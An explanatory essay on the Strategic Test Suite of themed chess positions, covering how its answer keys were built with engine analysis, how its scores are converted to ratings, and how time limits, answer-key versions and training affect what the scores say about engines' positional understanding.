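# Themed chess test positions as tests of positional understanding

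## Positional play and how a test position measures it

A themed suite is a collection of chess positions sorted by strategic idea. Each position has a list of moves that earn points, and chess programmers score engines (programs that play chess) by adding up the points the engines earn across the collection. The best-known suite, the Strategic Test Suite (STS), dates from 2008 to 2010 and has 1,500 positions under 15 themes, including knight outposts and open files. It is meant to measure how well an engine handles positional play, separately from the other skills that affect its wins and losses. Researchers who study neural networks later used the positions to test whether a network that plays chess well contains anything that corresponds to a human idea such as an outpost.

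### Tactics, strategy and positional understanding

A tactic is a short series of threats that the opponent cannot meet all at once. For example, a White knight on c7 can check the Black king on e8 and attack the rook on a8. If Black cannot capture the knight, the king must move, and White then takes the rook. Anyone who knows the rules can follow these moves to the end and count the material White wins.

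Strategy is concerned with lasting advantages that win nothing right away. Suppose White has a knight on d5, protected by a pawn on e4, and Black has lost the c-pawn and pushed the e-pawn to e5. Pawns capture diagonally forward and never move back, so no Black pawn can ever attack the knight. Players call such a square an outpost. From d5 the knight attacks b6, c7, e7 and f6, all in Black's half of the board, and Black must either leave it there or trade a bishop or knight for it. White has no forced sequence to play, but is a little better and will probably keep that edge ten moves later.

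Positional understanding is the players' name for skill in judging a position when nobody can calculate a forced win. Illingworth's *How To Play Positional Chess* separates a dynamic approach, which uses the energy of the pieces for immediate threats, from a strategic one, in which a player improves the placement of the pieces, limits the opponent's good moves and works for favourable changes in the pawn structure. Players largely agree on what to look at. The Sydney Academy of Chess gives its pupils a list, which it credits to the nineteenth-century world champion Steinitz, that includes development, mobility, the centre, weak and strong squares, pawn structure and open lines. A blog post, *Mastering the Quiet Game*, defines positional understanding as the ability to evaluate a position by more than material, and most of its list matches Steinitz's. These are teaching pages, which are the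 right kind of source for the meaning of a players' term. The academy also notes that one side rarely has all the advantages. This matters for testing because much of the skill lies in weighing them, for example an outpost for White against a better pawn structure for Black.

Whether an advantage is tactical or strategic depends on how far ahead the player or program calculates. If the knight on d5 will win a pawn by force eleven moves from now, a human player considers the advantage strategic. No human calculates that far in an ordinary position, but a program that does can treat the advantage as a tactic.

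### How an engine picks a move

Most engines combine search, which looks ahead through possible continuations, with evaluation, which scores how good a position is for one side. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis on an engine of that name, describes the standard scheme. The engine tries each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. A position has about 35 legal moves on average and a game lasts about 80 half-moves, so the full tree has roughly 10¹²³ positions, too many for any computer to search. The engine therefore stops at some depth and evaluates the positions there.

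The engine then works back to the current position, assuming that each side picks its best move. Suppose White is choosing between a pawn capture and the knight move to d5, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to the capture lead to positions worth +0.9 and −0.4 pawns for White, and the replies to the knight move lead to positions worth +0.2 and +0.3. Black would choose the reply that is worse for White in each case, so the capture counts as −0.4 and the knight move as +0.2, and the engine plays the knight move. Real engines also use alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the choice and at best lets the search go about twice as deep in the same time. At the end of each line, the engine follows captures until the position settles, because otherwise it might count a pawn that its queen has just taken and miss the recapture that loses the queen.

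In this scheme a lasting advantage has to enter through the evaluation. If an outpost will pay off only beyond the depth where the search stops, the engine has no reason to prefer the knight on d5 unless the evaluation rates that position higher. For decades programmers wrote the preference in by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, evaluated a position s as a weighted sum:

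v(s, w) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Each φ is a feature that a programmer defined, and each w is that feature's weight. The features include material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and outposts. Lai's breakdown of Stockfish, from about a year earlier, lists a bonus for a knight or bishop on an outpost and another for a rook on an open file. Anyone can check whether an engine of this kind has a notion of outposts by reading its source code, though the code doesn't show whether the weight is right.

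AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has no such line. Its makers gave it the rules and no other knowledge of chess. One neural network takes the position and returns two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The policy p assigns a probability to each move before any search. The value v estimates the expected result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to shrink the quantity

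l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, so the squared term pulls the value towards that result. The search probabilities π reflect how often the search visited each move, so the middle term pulls the policy towards the search's choices. The last term keeps the parameters small. In play, the search favours moves with high probability, high value and few visits so far, then chooses a move according to the visit counts. This makes the search very selective, so AlphaZero looked at 80 thousand positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

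Stockfish has since adopted a neural evaluation too. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) report in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the value estimates of an earlier version, which used human chess heuristics. The old outpost bonus presumably influenced the new network, but it can no longer be traced to a specific line of code.

Evaluations are given either in pawns or as an expected result, and a formula converts one into the other. Ruoss and colleagues use the formula from the chess site Lichess: win percentage = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c)), where c is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. A one-pawn advantage converts to about 59 percent and a positional advantage of 0.3 pawns to about 53 percent, so an engine can misjudge a strategic feature quite badly and still look sensible in most games.

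### The same engine with and without search

Since policy, value and search are separate parts, a tester can switch off the search and take the move with the highest policy probability. The tester can also use the value alone, by scoring the position after each legal move and taking the one that is worst for the opponent. Ruoss and colleagues measured the effect of switching off search. They ran AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles, in a tournament with 400 games per pair of players. They also tested them on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a solution only if every move matched. "Search" in the table means 400 simulated continuations per move. Elo is the usual chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91 percent.

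| Engine | Move chosen by | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | value alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | value alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | search | 2858 | 99.6% |

The full AlphaZero program is rated 693 points above its policy alone, so by the Elo formula it would score about 98 percent against that policy. A claim that "AlphaZero" finds a certain kind of move is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the policy or the full program made the move. The results in the puzzle column are not enough evidence on their own to judge strategy, because a puzzle with one exact solution mostly tests tactics, and a policy that misses a five-move combination may still put its knights on good squares.

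Some engines don't search at all. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations of 15.3 billion moves. It plays the legal move it rates highest, without looking anything up or exploring continuations. It still reached 2299 in the same tournament and solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles. Stockfish had used search to produce the evaluations in the training data.

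### What a test position is

A test position comes with a move to find and a time limit. The programmer gives the position to the engine and compares its move with the answer key. This is an efficient way to test an engine. A whole game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, which Lai puts at less than two bits of information for all the computation involved, and the result doesn't show which moves decided the game. Lai ran the STS at a tenth of a second per position, so all 1,500 positions take two and a half minutes, and the points are grouped by theme.

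Lai used the STS total to measure the "positional understanding" of his engine, Giraffe, because the STS positions have no deep tactical lines. That choice is reasonable, but the time limit still affects the score considerably. An engine that searches longer is more likely to find the right move by calculating its consequences, however well or badly it evaluates features such as outposts. Because Giraffe's neural evaluation was slow, Lai also tested it with limits of half a second and one second, to see how it did when it could search as many positions as its rivals.

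Whatever the limit, the score depends only on the move, not on what led up to it. People who write about engines nonetheless readily infer understanding from the move. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) present a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. One of their networks finds the only move that draws, king to g7, and evaluates the position as drawn. They offer this as one of several positions that show "a humanlike understanding of the game". The network's move and evaluation are both correct, but one position cannot settle whether it has anything like the general idea of a fortress.

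### Looking inside the network

A neural network can also be studied through its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) uses STS positions to examine the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. Each layer of that transformer produces 1,024 activations for each of the 79 symbols that encode the position and a candidate move.

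A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a label, such as "outpost" or "no outpost", from the activations. The simplest kind uses a direction v in activation space for which vᵀr is higher when the activations r come from a position with an outpost than when they come from a position without one. If the probe also correctly classifies positions that were not in its training data, the activations contain information that correlates with the label.

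Suppose an engine plays the credited move in 90 of 100 outpost positions. It may have a hand-written bonus for knights on outposts, or it may have searched far enough to find that the knight move wins a pawn. A policy network that tends to play knight moves into the centre might also score many of the same points. The score alone doesn't show whether the engine represents outposts in a way that would carry over to other positions, or only plays the right move in these.

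## How the Strategic Test Suite was built

### Earlier test sets

Programmers were testing engines on collections of positions long before the STS. One of the best-known collections came from a book for human players, Fred Reinfeld's *Win at Chess* (1945). It has 300 positions, mostly from master games, and in nearly all of them the side to move has a combination that wins quickly. In the first, White moves the queen to g6, where Black's f-pawn can take it, but if it does, a White knight recaptures on g6 with checkmate. A short search reaches the end of such a combination, so engines do well on these positions. Lang and Smith (1993), in *A Test Suite for Chess Programs*, report that Deep Thought, a leading chess machine of the late 1980s, solved 297 of 299, which led to claims that the best computers had outgrown the set. They consider the set a good test of sharp tactics and of little else.

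Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published a test in 1982 that both humans and programs could take. ChessBase's *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62* describes its main purpose as measuring positional understanding, although 12 of its 24 positions are tactical. In the other 12, the answer is a pawn lever, a pawn move that challenges an enemy pawn in order to open a line or change the pawn structure. The subject has two minutes per position and writes down up to four moves in order of preference. According to Kopec Chess Services, the best move earns one point if the subject put it first, a half if second, a third if third and a quarter if fourth.

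This partial credit suited humans better than engines. Alpha-beta pruning establishes that the other moves are no better than the chosen one, but not how they rank among themselves, so most programs couldn't produce a reliable ranked list. Marsland raises the problem in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited*. In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated* (1993), Benn and Kopec avoided it by recording each engine's choice after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds. An engine earned a full point if it chose the best move at 120 seconds. Otherwise, it earned half a point if it last chose that move at 90 seconds, a third at 60 and a quarter at 30.

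Programs did much better on the tactical half. In Marsland's tables, 21 programs of the 1980s solved an average of 9.9 of the 12 tactical positions but only 5.5 of the 12 levers. None solved the lever in position 2, one solved the lever in position 23, and three solved the lever in position 9. All three positions involve giving up a pawn for a positional advantage. The gap remained in 1993, when the six commercial engines that Benn and Kopec tested averaged 9.2 on the tactical positions and 3.9 on the levers.

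The test came with a table that converts a human player's points into a rating. A score of 9 to 12 corresponds to 2000–2199, and 17 or more to at least 2400. Kopec Chess Services, which sells the test, claims that scores have matched the ratings of humans and machines very reliably, but it gives no figures. The table overrates machines. Belle, a chess computer rated 2150, scored 18.25 in 1981, which the table converts to 2400 or more. Benn and Kopec could compare four of their engines with the Swedish rating list, which is based on hundreds of games per engine. The test rated these engines 170 to 260 points too high, though it ranked them in the right order apart from a tie. The total alone is a poor guide to positional skill, because an engine that finds nearly all the tactics can score as high as a master without understanding pawn play as well.

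Twenty-four positions are also too few, and Marsland adds that they leave out many important ideas and structures. For example, the test has no set of outpost or open-file positions on which a programmer could check an engine.

Hans Berliner, Kopec and Ed Northam tried to fill that gap with a classification of chess themes, which they set out in *A taxonomy of concepts for evaluating chess strength* (1990). According to Lang and Smith, it had about 82 categories, and the three planned a test set of about 500 positions to go with it. Berliner told Lang and Smith privately that the project had produced only about 20 positions before the three stopped. Lang and Smith put this down to the team's very high standards of quality and accuracy.

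Lang and Smith scanned diagrams from chess books and collected 5,551 positions, roughly 800 of them positional, from about 25 sources. They describe themselves as poor chess players and took the answers from the books' analysis. They guessed that 2 to 3 percent of the questions were faulty. They sorted the files by source, difficulty and broad type, so a programmer could learn that an engine was weak in positional play but not which positional idea it handled badly. They rejected an easier method, which takes positions from grandmaster games and counts whatever the grandmaster played as correct. Such a test can't measure a player stronger than those grandmasters, and many positions have more than one good move.

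### Choosing the positions for the first theme

Swaminathan Natarajan began the STS in 2008 and posted about it as swami on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers. His post *'STS' Test Suite* offered 100 positions on undermining and listed eight more themes he wanted to cover. He found the work painfully slow and asked for help. Dann Corbit, who had long experience with test sets, joined him as co-author, and they released the first theme shortly after New Year 2009.

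Natarajan first looked for positions in grandmaster games. In a later thread, *'STS' Test Suite (v2.0)* (2009), he wrote that he had found hardly any good ones and that he didn't trust the grandmasters' moves. He found many more in the games of Rybka, the strongest engine of the time. For the first theme he searched mostly through games by Rybka 3 and chose positions where it attacked or weakened the enemy pawns, so almost all the answers are pawn moves.

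He then ran an older version, Rybka 2.2n2, on each position for about a minute and compared its evaluations of the best and second-best moves. He dropped positions where the best move led by less than 0.20 pawns, which ensures that each remaining position has one clear answer. By the Lichess formula, a gain of 0.20 pawns in a level position raises the expected result from 50 to about 52 percent. Two sound positional moves often differ by much less than 0.20 pawns.

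Corbit analysed the positions that had passed for hours with Rybka, Zappa and Naum, three of the leading engines, and kept only those where all three agreed that the best move led by the required margin. Natarajan mentions five hours of analysis. This is plausibly the figure for a single position, because Corbit's posts in *'STS' Test Suite* (2009) give each engine 100 minutes per position, or five hours in total. He also threw out positions whose answers were correct but too hard to be useful. His example was a position that Rybka would need 50 hours to solve.

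One disputed position shows how the vetting worked. In the third undermining position, White's king stands on a4, next to a Black pawn on a5 that is protected by a pawn on b6. The key move pushes a White pawn to c5, where it attacks the b6 pawn. If the b6 pawn captures, it no longer protects a5, and the king takes the pawn there. The programmer Will Singleton suggested that a rook move to d5 was just as good, so Corbit had his engines analyse the positions after both moves. Rybka put White ahead by 4.07 pawns after the pawn move and 3.58 after the rook move. Naum rated the rook move slightly higher, at 3.93 against 3.90. Corbit concluded that Singleton's move was nearly as good as the key move. The margin between two moves depends on the engine and how long it runs, even after more than an hour and a half of analysis.

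In this position White is winning whichever of the two moves he plays. Robert Hyatt, the author of the engine Crafty, objected in *'STS' Test Suite (v2.0)* that many of the positions were really tactical. In his experience the best positional move is usually only slightly better than the next one, so he would have thrown out the positions that Natarajan kept. Natarajan conceded that a best move that leads by four pawns suggests tactics, though he said there were few such positions. He even wondered whether he should stop calling the suite positional. Corbit answered that "strategy is just very deep tactics" and that a set was useful if all its positions involved the same concept.

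Both men have a point, but they wanted different things. Hyatt wanted positions for tuning an evaluation, where a deep search shouldn't help. The 0.20 rule works against that, because a move can lead clearly after a minute's search if the search has already found something concrete. But without some margin, the answer key would have rested on differences that the next version of Rybka might have reversed. The rule gave Natarajan and Corbit more reliable answers, but it also favored positions in which the advantage tends to show up quickly.

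Rybka supplied the games, an older version of it applied the cut-off, and Rybka was also one of the three engines that had to agree. Natarajan warned that this made the suite unsuitable for testing Rybka, and recommended it for engines rated below about 2900.

### How far the later themes followed the same steps

In *'STS' Test Suite (v2.0)*, posted when the second theme, open files and diagonals, was released in April 2009, Natarajan describes the same steps. He searched Rybka's games, compared the top two moves, checked that the position fitted the theme, and left Corbit to have three engines confirm it. The rule that the two moves be 0.20 pawns apart did not always hold, though. A few records in a list of the second theme's positions that a user posted there give the full ten points to two different moves, which can hardly have been that far apart in the analysis that produced those points.

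In *Bishop Verses Knight EPD test suite*, Corbit vouches for the answers to the fifth theme, bishop against knight, by saying that powerful engines had analysed the positions heavily. For the sixth theme, recapturing, Natarajan sent Corbit about 160 candidates, of which 100 passed, and top engines analysed each one for hours, according to swami (2009), in *STS (v6.0)*. This theme includes versions of the same position slightly changed so that a different piece should recapture, so at least some of its positions did not come straight from a game.

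Neither announcement names the engines or repeats the figure of 0.20. The home page of the Strategic Test Suite says more loosely that, across the whole collection, the authors recorded only plans that brought a definite plus in evaluation. It also thanks several organisations for their free game files, including CCRL, CEGT and SSDF, which run rating lists for engines, so the later themes probably drew on many engines' games and not only on Rybka's. There is good evidence that engines checked the answers at least through the sixth theme, and the general rule suggests that they checked the rest too. It is less certain that three engines always had to agree on a lead of 0.20.

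The finished suite has 100 positions for each theme. The 15 themes, with the numbers that the Chess Programming Wiki gives them, fall into three broad groups:

- Pawn moves: undermining (1), advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn (8), advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn (9), and pawn play in the center (13).
- Placing the pieces: open files and diagonals (2), knight outposts (3), square vacancy (4), activity of the king (11), center control (12), and queens and rooks on the seventh rank (14).
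- Exchanges: bishop against knight (5), recapturing (6), offering a simplification (7), simplification (10), and avoiding pointless exchanges (15).

Only three of the nine themes that Natarajan first had in mind appear under their own names: undermining, outposts and simplification. The other six were blockade, prophylaxis (moves that prevent the opponent's plan), counterplay, positional sacrifice, weaknesses and initiative. He didn't explain why he dropped them, but many of the themes he used can be recognised from the move itself, such as a knight moving to a certain square or a pawn advancing on a certain side of the board. *STS (v12.0)* (Swaminathan, 2010), which announced the twelfth theme in July 2010, even excludes pawn moves from center control. Someone searching through engine games can quickly spot a rook reaching the seventh rank, but to spot a prophylactic move they would have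 to work out what the opponent was about to do.

### Reading a record

Each position takes up one line in a format called EPD, for Extended Position Description. rebel13.nl (2022), the website of the engine author Ed Schröder, gives an example with these fields:

- `1r6/1R2bk2/P3p1pp/4Pp2/1r1P3P/1N2B1P1/5PK1/8` is the board, from the eighth rank at the top to the first. Slashes separate the ranks, capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares. `1r6` therefore means one empty square, a Black rook on b8 and six more empty squares.
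- `w` means that White is to move.
- The two dashes mean that neither side can castle and that no pawn can capture *en passant*.
- `bm Rxb4` names the best move, in which the White rook on b7 takes the Black rook on b4.
- `c0` is a comment field, which the STS uses for the points. Each credited move stands next to its value: `Rxb4=10, Rxb8=9, Na5=7, Nc5=2`.

Records in the original files end with an `id` field that gives the theme and a number, for example "Square Vacancy.042". An engine earns ten points here for taking the Black rook on b4, and nine for taking the one on b8, which also trades a pair of rooks. Two knight moves both rescue the knight from Black's attack and protect the rook on b7, but one earns seven points and the other earns two. Any other move earns nothing. The `bm` and `c0` fields don't always agree. In another record that rebel13.nl prints, `bm` names one bishop move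 while `c0` gives the ten points to a different one.

In the STS an engine names only one move and can earn points for a move that isn't the best, whereas the Bratko-Kopec test gave a subject a fraction of a point for listing the right move below a wrong one. Programmers can therefore report both the number of positions solved and the total points from the same run. In the thread *Strategic Test Suite 1.0*, Jesper Nielsen reported that his engine Pupsi2, given ten seconds per position on the undermining theme, found the top-scored move in 57 positions and collected 656 of 1,000 points. The engine earned 570 points for those 57 moves and the other 86 in the remaining 43 positions, an average of two points each.

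The suite has 1,500 positions worth up to ten points each, so a perfect score is 15,000. Programmers mostly use the version by Ferdinand Mosca, who revised the records and adapted them for an analysis tool. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, his revised files date from May 2015. The files keep the 15 themes of 100 positions each. Mosca later wrote a program that runs an engine through the suite and converts its points into a rating. The point values are older than his revision, since they already appear in the `c0` field of records from 2009 that a user posted in the thread *STS (v4.0)*.

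### Who set the points

rebel13.nl describes how the points came about. The strongest engines of the time analysed each position, and the four best moves received between one and ten points. The site gives no formula for turning an evaluation into points, and jomega, in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, a post on Lichess, calls the scale arbitrary. The points are also less exact than they look. Among the records in *STS (v4.0)*, positions 21 and 90 of the square vacancy theme are the same position. The best move gets ten points both times, but two other queen moves get four points each in one record and five in the other, and a further queen move earns three points in one record and nothing in the other. Two analyses of one position evidently led to slightly different keys.

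The points also do not depend on whether a move fits the theme. In position 42 of the same theme, where the idea is to place the queen on an empty square near the enemy, the queen move to f5 earns ten points and a quiet king move to g2 earns four. The king move is unrelated to the theme but earns points because the engines rated it reasonably good.

Calling the STS "expert-scored" would therefore be misleading without some qualification. Natarajan used human judgement about chess to assign positions to themes. Corbit chose which candidates to keep, mainly by the engines' evaluations, and the engines also supplied the best moves, the margins and the points. This method favours positions with an immediate, short-term strategic advantage. Natarajan and Corbit note on the home page of the Strategic Test Suite that most of the positions are of this kind, and that "it could be called tactical Strategy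 (or threatening moves)". They left out ordinary plans that bring no significant plus in an engine's evaluation, although much of positional play consists of such plans.

In 2022 rebel13.nl published two new answer keys for the same 1,500 positions, one from Stockfish 15 and one from Leela Chess Zero. Each engine had 15 seconds per position.

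## What the scores say about engines

Programmers who run the STS usually want to know how strong their engine is, so a few people have written tools that convert the points into a rating.

### From points to a rating

Mathias Gemuh wrote an early tool of this kind. According to *sts elo estimate*, a page on the suite's website, a programmer enters the total from the first ten themes and gets a rating on the scale of CCRL 40/4, a list in which engines have four minutes for every 40 moves. Mosca's program, STS-Rating, runs the engine through all 15 themes and does the conversion itself. Mosca posts on TalkChess as Ferdy, and the formula comes from Ferdy, in *STS test suite and engine analysis interface*:

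rating = 44.523 × score − 242.85

The score is the percentage of the 15,000 points that the engine earned. In a run that another user posted in the thread, Stockfish 6 earned 12,087 points, or 80.58 percent. Multiplying by 44.523 gives 3,587.7, and subtracting 242.85 leaves 3,344.8, so the program printed a rating of 3345. CCRL had Stockfish 6 at 3314, give or take 14. The same user's run of Nirvanachess 2.1c gave 3012, against 3029 on the CCRL list. Those are good estimates for a test that took under four minutes per engine.

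In 2021, Ferdy told a user that the two constants came from a linear regression. Engines of very different strengths are run through the suite, and a straight line is fitted to their percentage scores and their ratings on a list such as CCRL. On that line, one percentage point corresponds to 44.5 rating points, and a single top-scored move to about 3.

The formula gives −243 at 0 percent and 4209 at 100 percent. Neither number describes a real engine, because the line only summarises the engines Mosca used to fit it. The formula is bound to fail near the top, because an engine that already plays every top-scored move can't score higher, however much stronger it gets.

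STS-Rating also uses the same line to print a rating for each theme. Stockfish 6 got 3631 for recapturing and 2936 for avoiding pointless exchanges. Nearly every engine in the thread scores well on the first theme and poorly on the second, so the gap mostly comes from the positions and their answer keys rather than from a weakness specific to Stockfish. Ferdy says he included the theme ratings just to see how the scores would look, and that each theme could have its own regression. Until someone does that, it makes sense to compare an engine's outpost score with other engines' outpost scores, but not with its own score on another theme.

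The STS total predicts ratings well, which makes it useful for estimating a rating quickly but less useful for measuring positional skill separately. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on Komodo, doubted in *an STS Tool retouched* that such a test would give results much different from the existing rating lists. He also disliked that it ignores the opening. In Mosca's thread, Kai Laskos said he thought the suite was the best test collection for approximating ratings from games, because tactical collections favour settings such as Houdini's tactical mode, which is not that engine's best setting in games. They can both be right, because the STS total tracks playing strength better than a tactical score does and therefore adds little information about positional skill beyond the rating.

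### The time limit

Mosca fitted the formula with 0.2 seconds per position on his own computer. Other people's computers are faster or slower, so STS-Rating first runs a benchmark, which took 2.5534 seconds on Mosca's machine, and adjusts the limit. The times it prints fit a simple proportion:

time per position = 0.2 s × (benchmark time on this machine ÷ 2.5534 s)

The adjustment is rough. Later in the thread, the user MikeB posted the program's output from his Mac Pro. The benchmark took 3.157 seconds in one run and 2.537 in another, so the same computer got 247 milliseconds per position the first time and 199 the second.

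A longer time limit can raise the rating by more than 500 points. In *Engine ELO estimation*, Necromancer describes an engine, Tunguska, that CCRL rated 2417. STS-Rating gave it 2435 with half a second per position and 2956 with five seconds. Srdja Matovic replied that the formula assumes 0.2 seconds, but couldn't explain a jump of that size.

The explanation is probably that list ratings are relative. In a game with a slower time limit, the opponent also has more time, so an engine's rating stays roughly the same. A test position doesn't get harder when the engine has more time. Tunguska's score rose from about 60 to 72 percent, and because the formula doesn't account for time, it converted the extra 12 points into more than 500 rating points. Necromancer suggested fitting a separate line for each time limit, which would fix the problem if someone collected the data. Matovic added that CCRL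 had since rescaled its blitz list, lowering Tunguska from 2445 to 2373, so the formula's estimates are now somewhat high even at the right time limit.

Extra time helps much less near the top of the scale. In 2024 a user called chesskobra got 88.3 percent on an old laptop with one thread and two seconds per position, and 88.9 percent on a modern desktop with 16 threads and eight seconds. In *STS with pv*, Ferdy (2024) advised giving the engine more time, but said that the latest engines prefer a different best move in some positions.

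### Why Lc0 scored so badly

The three results that jomega published on Lichess fit Mosca's line to within two rating points, a difference due to rounding. Stockfish 14 scored 84.7 percent (a rating of 3530), Komodo 12.1.1 81.4 percent (3382) and Lc0 0.27.0, a version of Leela Chess Zero, 61.8 percent (2507). If the ratings were right, Lc0 would be 1,023 points weaker than Stockfish and, by the Elo formula, would score about one point in 360 games against it.

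That can't be a fair picture of Lc0, which Schröder counted among the strongest engines when he made his new answer keys for rebel13.nl.

The time limit is the most likely cause. jomega later gave Stockfish three seconds per position and described this as almost 40 times what the program had allowed, so the engines in the original run had about 0.08 seconds per position. Lc0 runs a large neural network on each position it searches, normally on a graphics card. Even at AlphaZero's 80 thousand positions per second, which took specialised hardware, it would have searched only about 6,400 positions in that time, and a home computer would manage far fewer. Engines of this type are much weaker without search. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Lc0's policy without search was 566 Elo points weaker than Lc0 with search.

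The benchmark may make matters worse. It gives a fast computer less time per position, which is fair to engines that run on the processor. But it probably measures only the processor, not how quickly the machine can run Lc0's network. Mosca also fitted his line around 2015, before Lc0 existed.

jomega gives the engine versions and enough information to work out the time limit, but doesn't name the processor, the graphics card or the network file that Lc0 loaded. The network matters because Lc0 can run many different ones, and they vary a lot in size and strength. Schröder's description of his own analysis is more complete. He specifies a 130-megabyte network, the one recommended for the time he gave Lc0, and he warns users that several engines do badly at a tenth of a second and should have a full second. So the 61.8 percent tells us how Lc0 did in 0.08 seconds on an unknown computer. It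 is very weak evidence about Lc0's positional understanding.

### The answer key changes the percentage

In *STS re-re-re-re-re-visited* (2022), Schröder, posting under his forum name Rebel, scored the same six engines with both of his new keys, at a tenth of a second per position. Berserk 9 got 82.3 percent with the Stockfish key and 88.8 percent with the Lc0 key. The other five engines also did better with the Lc0 key, by 5 to 8 points. The six engines ranked in the same order with both keys. The ratings in his table are the percentages multiplied by 40, so Berserk 9 is rated 3292 with the Stockfish key and 3552 with the Lc0 key.

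Matovic found a similar effect while answering laurietunnicliffe (2023), in *Test suites*. He gave Stockfish 15 a tenth of a second per position and scored it with the fourth version of the STS file. It found 1,052 top-scored moves and earned 13,530 points. Stockfish 6, a much weaker engine, had found 1,069 top-scored moves with an earlier file but earned only 12,087 points. When Stockfish 15 missed the top-scored move, it still averaged 6.7 points, compared with 3.2 for Stockfish 6. Better second choices could explain part of that difference, but most of it probably comes from a newer key that gives more points for alternative moves. Matovic also quotes a note from Mosca's program that limits the rating option to the third version of the file. The file version is about as necessary for interpreting an STS percentage as the time limit.

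### How much an engine scores by counting material

Lai's 2015 experiment compares the engine Giraffe with itself at different stages of training, so differences in search and speed don't affect the results. Lai first spent a few seconds teaching Giraffe's network a simple evaluation that counted little more than material. Giraffe then played against itself for about 72 hours on a 20-core machine. In each round it played 12 moves from each of 256 starting positions, and the training adjusted the network so that its evaluation of a position agreed better with its own evaluations a few moves later. Lai ran the STS at intervals during this training.

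With material knowledge only, Giraffe scored about 6,000 of the 15,000 points. After training it scored about 9,500, with peaks above 9,700. Lai took this as proof that Giraffe had acquired "a tremendous amount of positional understanding". He pointed out that the STS lacks deep tactics and that none of its positions had appeared in the training. The network stayed the same size, so it should have run at about the same speed, and the extra 3,500 points must have come from what it had learned.

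Some of what the network learned may not have been positional. Lai gave it maps of which pieces attack and defend each square, and from these it can learn that an attacked piece with no defender is about to be captured. That is tactical knowledge, and it would help on many STS positions. The experiment separates counting material from all the other knowledge an evaluation can contain, and positional understanding is only part of that knowledge.

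The 6,000 points are probably the most useful number in Lai's test, because they show that an engine can earn 40 percent of the suite's points without any knowledge of outposts or open files. Guessing would earn much less. The first record printed on rebel13.nl credits four moves with a total of 28 points, so in a position with 35 legal moves a random choice would earn 0.8 points on average, or 8 percent. The rest of the 40 percent comes from search, because some credited moves win material within a few moves, or avoid losing it, and an engine that only counts pieces can find them.

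Claims about positional understanding should be judged against this 40 percent, the score from counting material alone. Giraffe's 63 percent covers about 39 percent of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score, and Stockfish 14's 84.7 percent covers about 75 percent. These comparisons are rough because Lai measured the baseline with Giraffe's search at Giraffe's speed, and a faster engine that counted only material would probably score higher.

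The baseline surely differs between themes as well. The weakest engine in Ferdy's own runs, Satana 2.0.7, scored 36.5 percent overall, but 68 percent on simplification and 60 percent on recapturing, where the answers are often captures. It scored only 18 percent on avoiding pointless exchanges, so a score of 60 percent would be unremarkable on the first two themes but impressive on the last. Newer answer keys can also raise the baseline. Ferdy re-analysed 1,035 of the positions and awarded points in proportion to the evaluations of the ten best moves. On this version, the weakest engine he tested, CDrill 1800, scored 55 percent, and Stockfish 16.1 scored 92 percent. Lai's figure would therefore not serve as a baseline here, and someone would have to run a material-only engine on the re-analysed positions to get one.

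### Engines tuned on the suite

Lai also compared Giraffe with other engines and concluded that its evaluation was at least comparable to those of the best. He thought the suite probably understated how good Giraffe was, because many programmers had already written the STS themes into their evaluations by hand, and some had probably tuned their engines on such a well-known suite. He names no engine and offers no evidence of tuning, and the suspicion favours his own engine.

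It is reasonable to suspect that some engines have been tuned to the STS. In the thread where Mosca released his program, a programmer called lucasart suggested that people could improve their engines by using the STS score instead of playing tens of thousands of games to test every change. He expected this to work at least for weak engines. Anyone who follows that advice keeps the changes that raise the STS score, whether or not they help in other positions, so the score is no longer an independent test of the engine.

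A later experiment shows how much practice on test positions can raise a score. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested AlphaZero on 53 positions that chess players had designed to fool computers, and it solved 3.6 percent. After they let it start its training games from those positions, without telling it the answers, it solved 96 percent. It solved 88 percent when they trained it on a random part of the set and tested it on the rest, but only 12 percent when they trained it on one position and tested it on a different one. What it learned carried over to closely related positions but hardly any further.

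These were not STS positions, and a hand-tuned engine learns far less from each position than a neural network does. But the lesson applies to any test that people can practise on. In this respect, Giraffe's score is more trustworthy than the scores of engines whose programmers had a copy of the suite.

### AlphaZero with a large search budget

Zahavy and colleagues also used the STS, as one of five puzzle sets, to test whether a team of different players solves more puzzles than a single player. They trained one network to act as ten players, with an added input that specifies the player. Nine of the players received a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from the others, while player 0 trained only to win.

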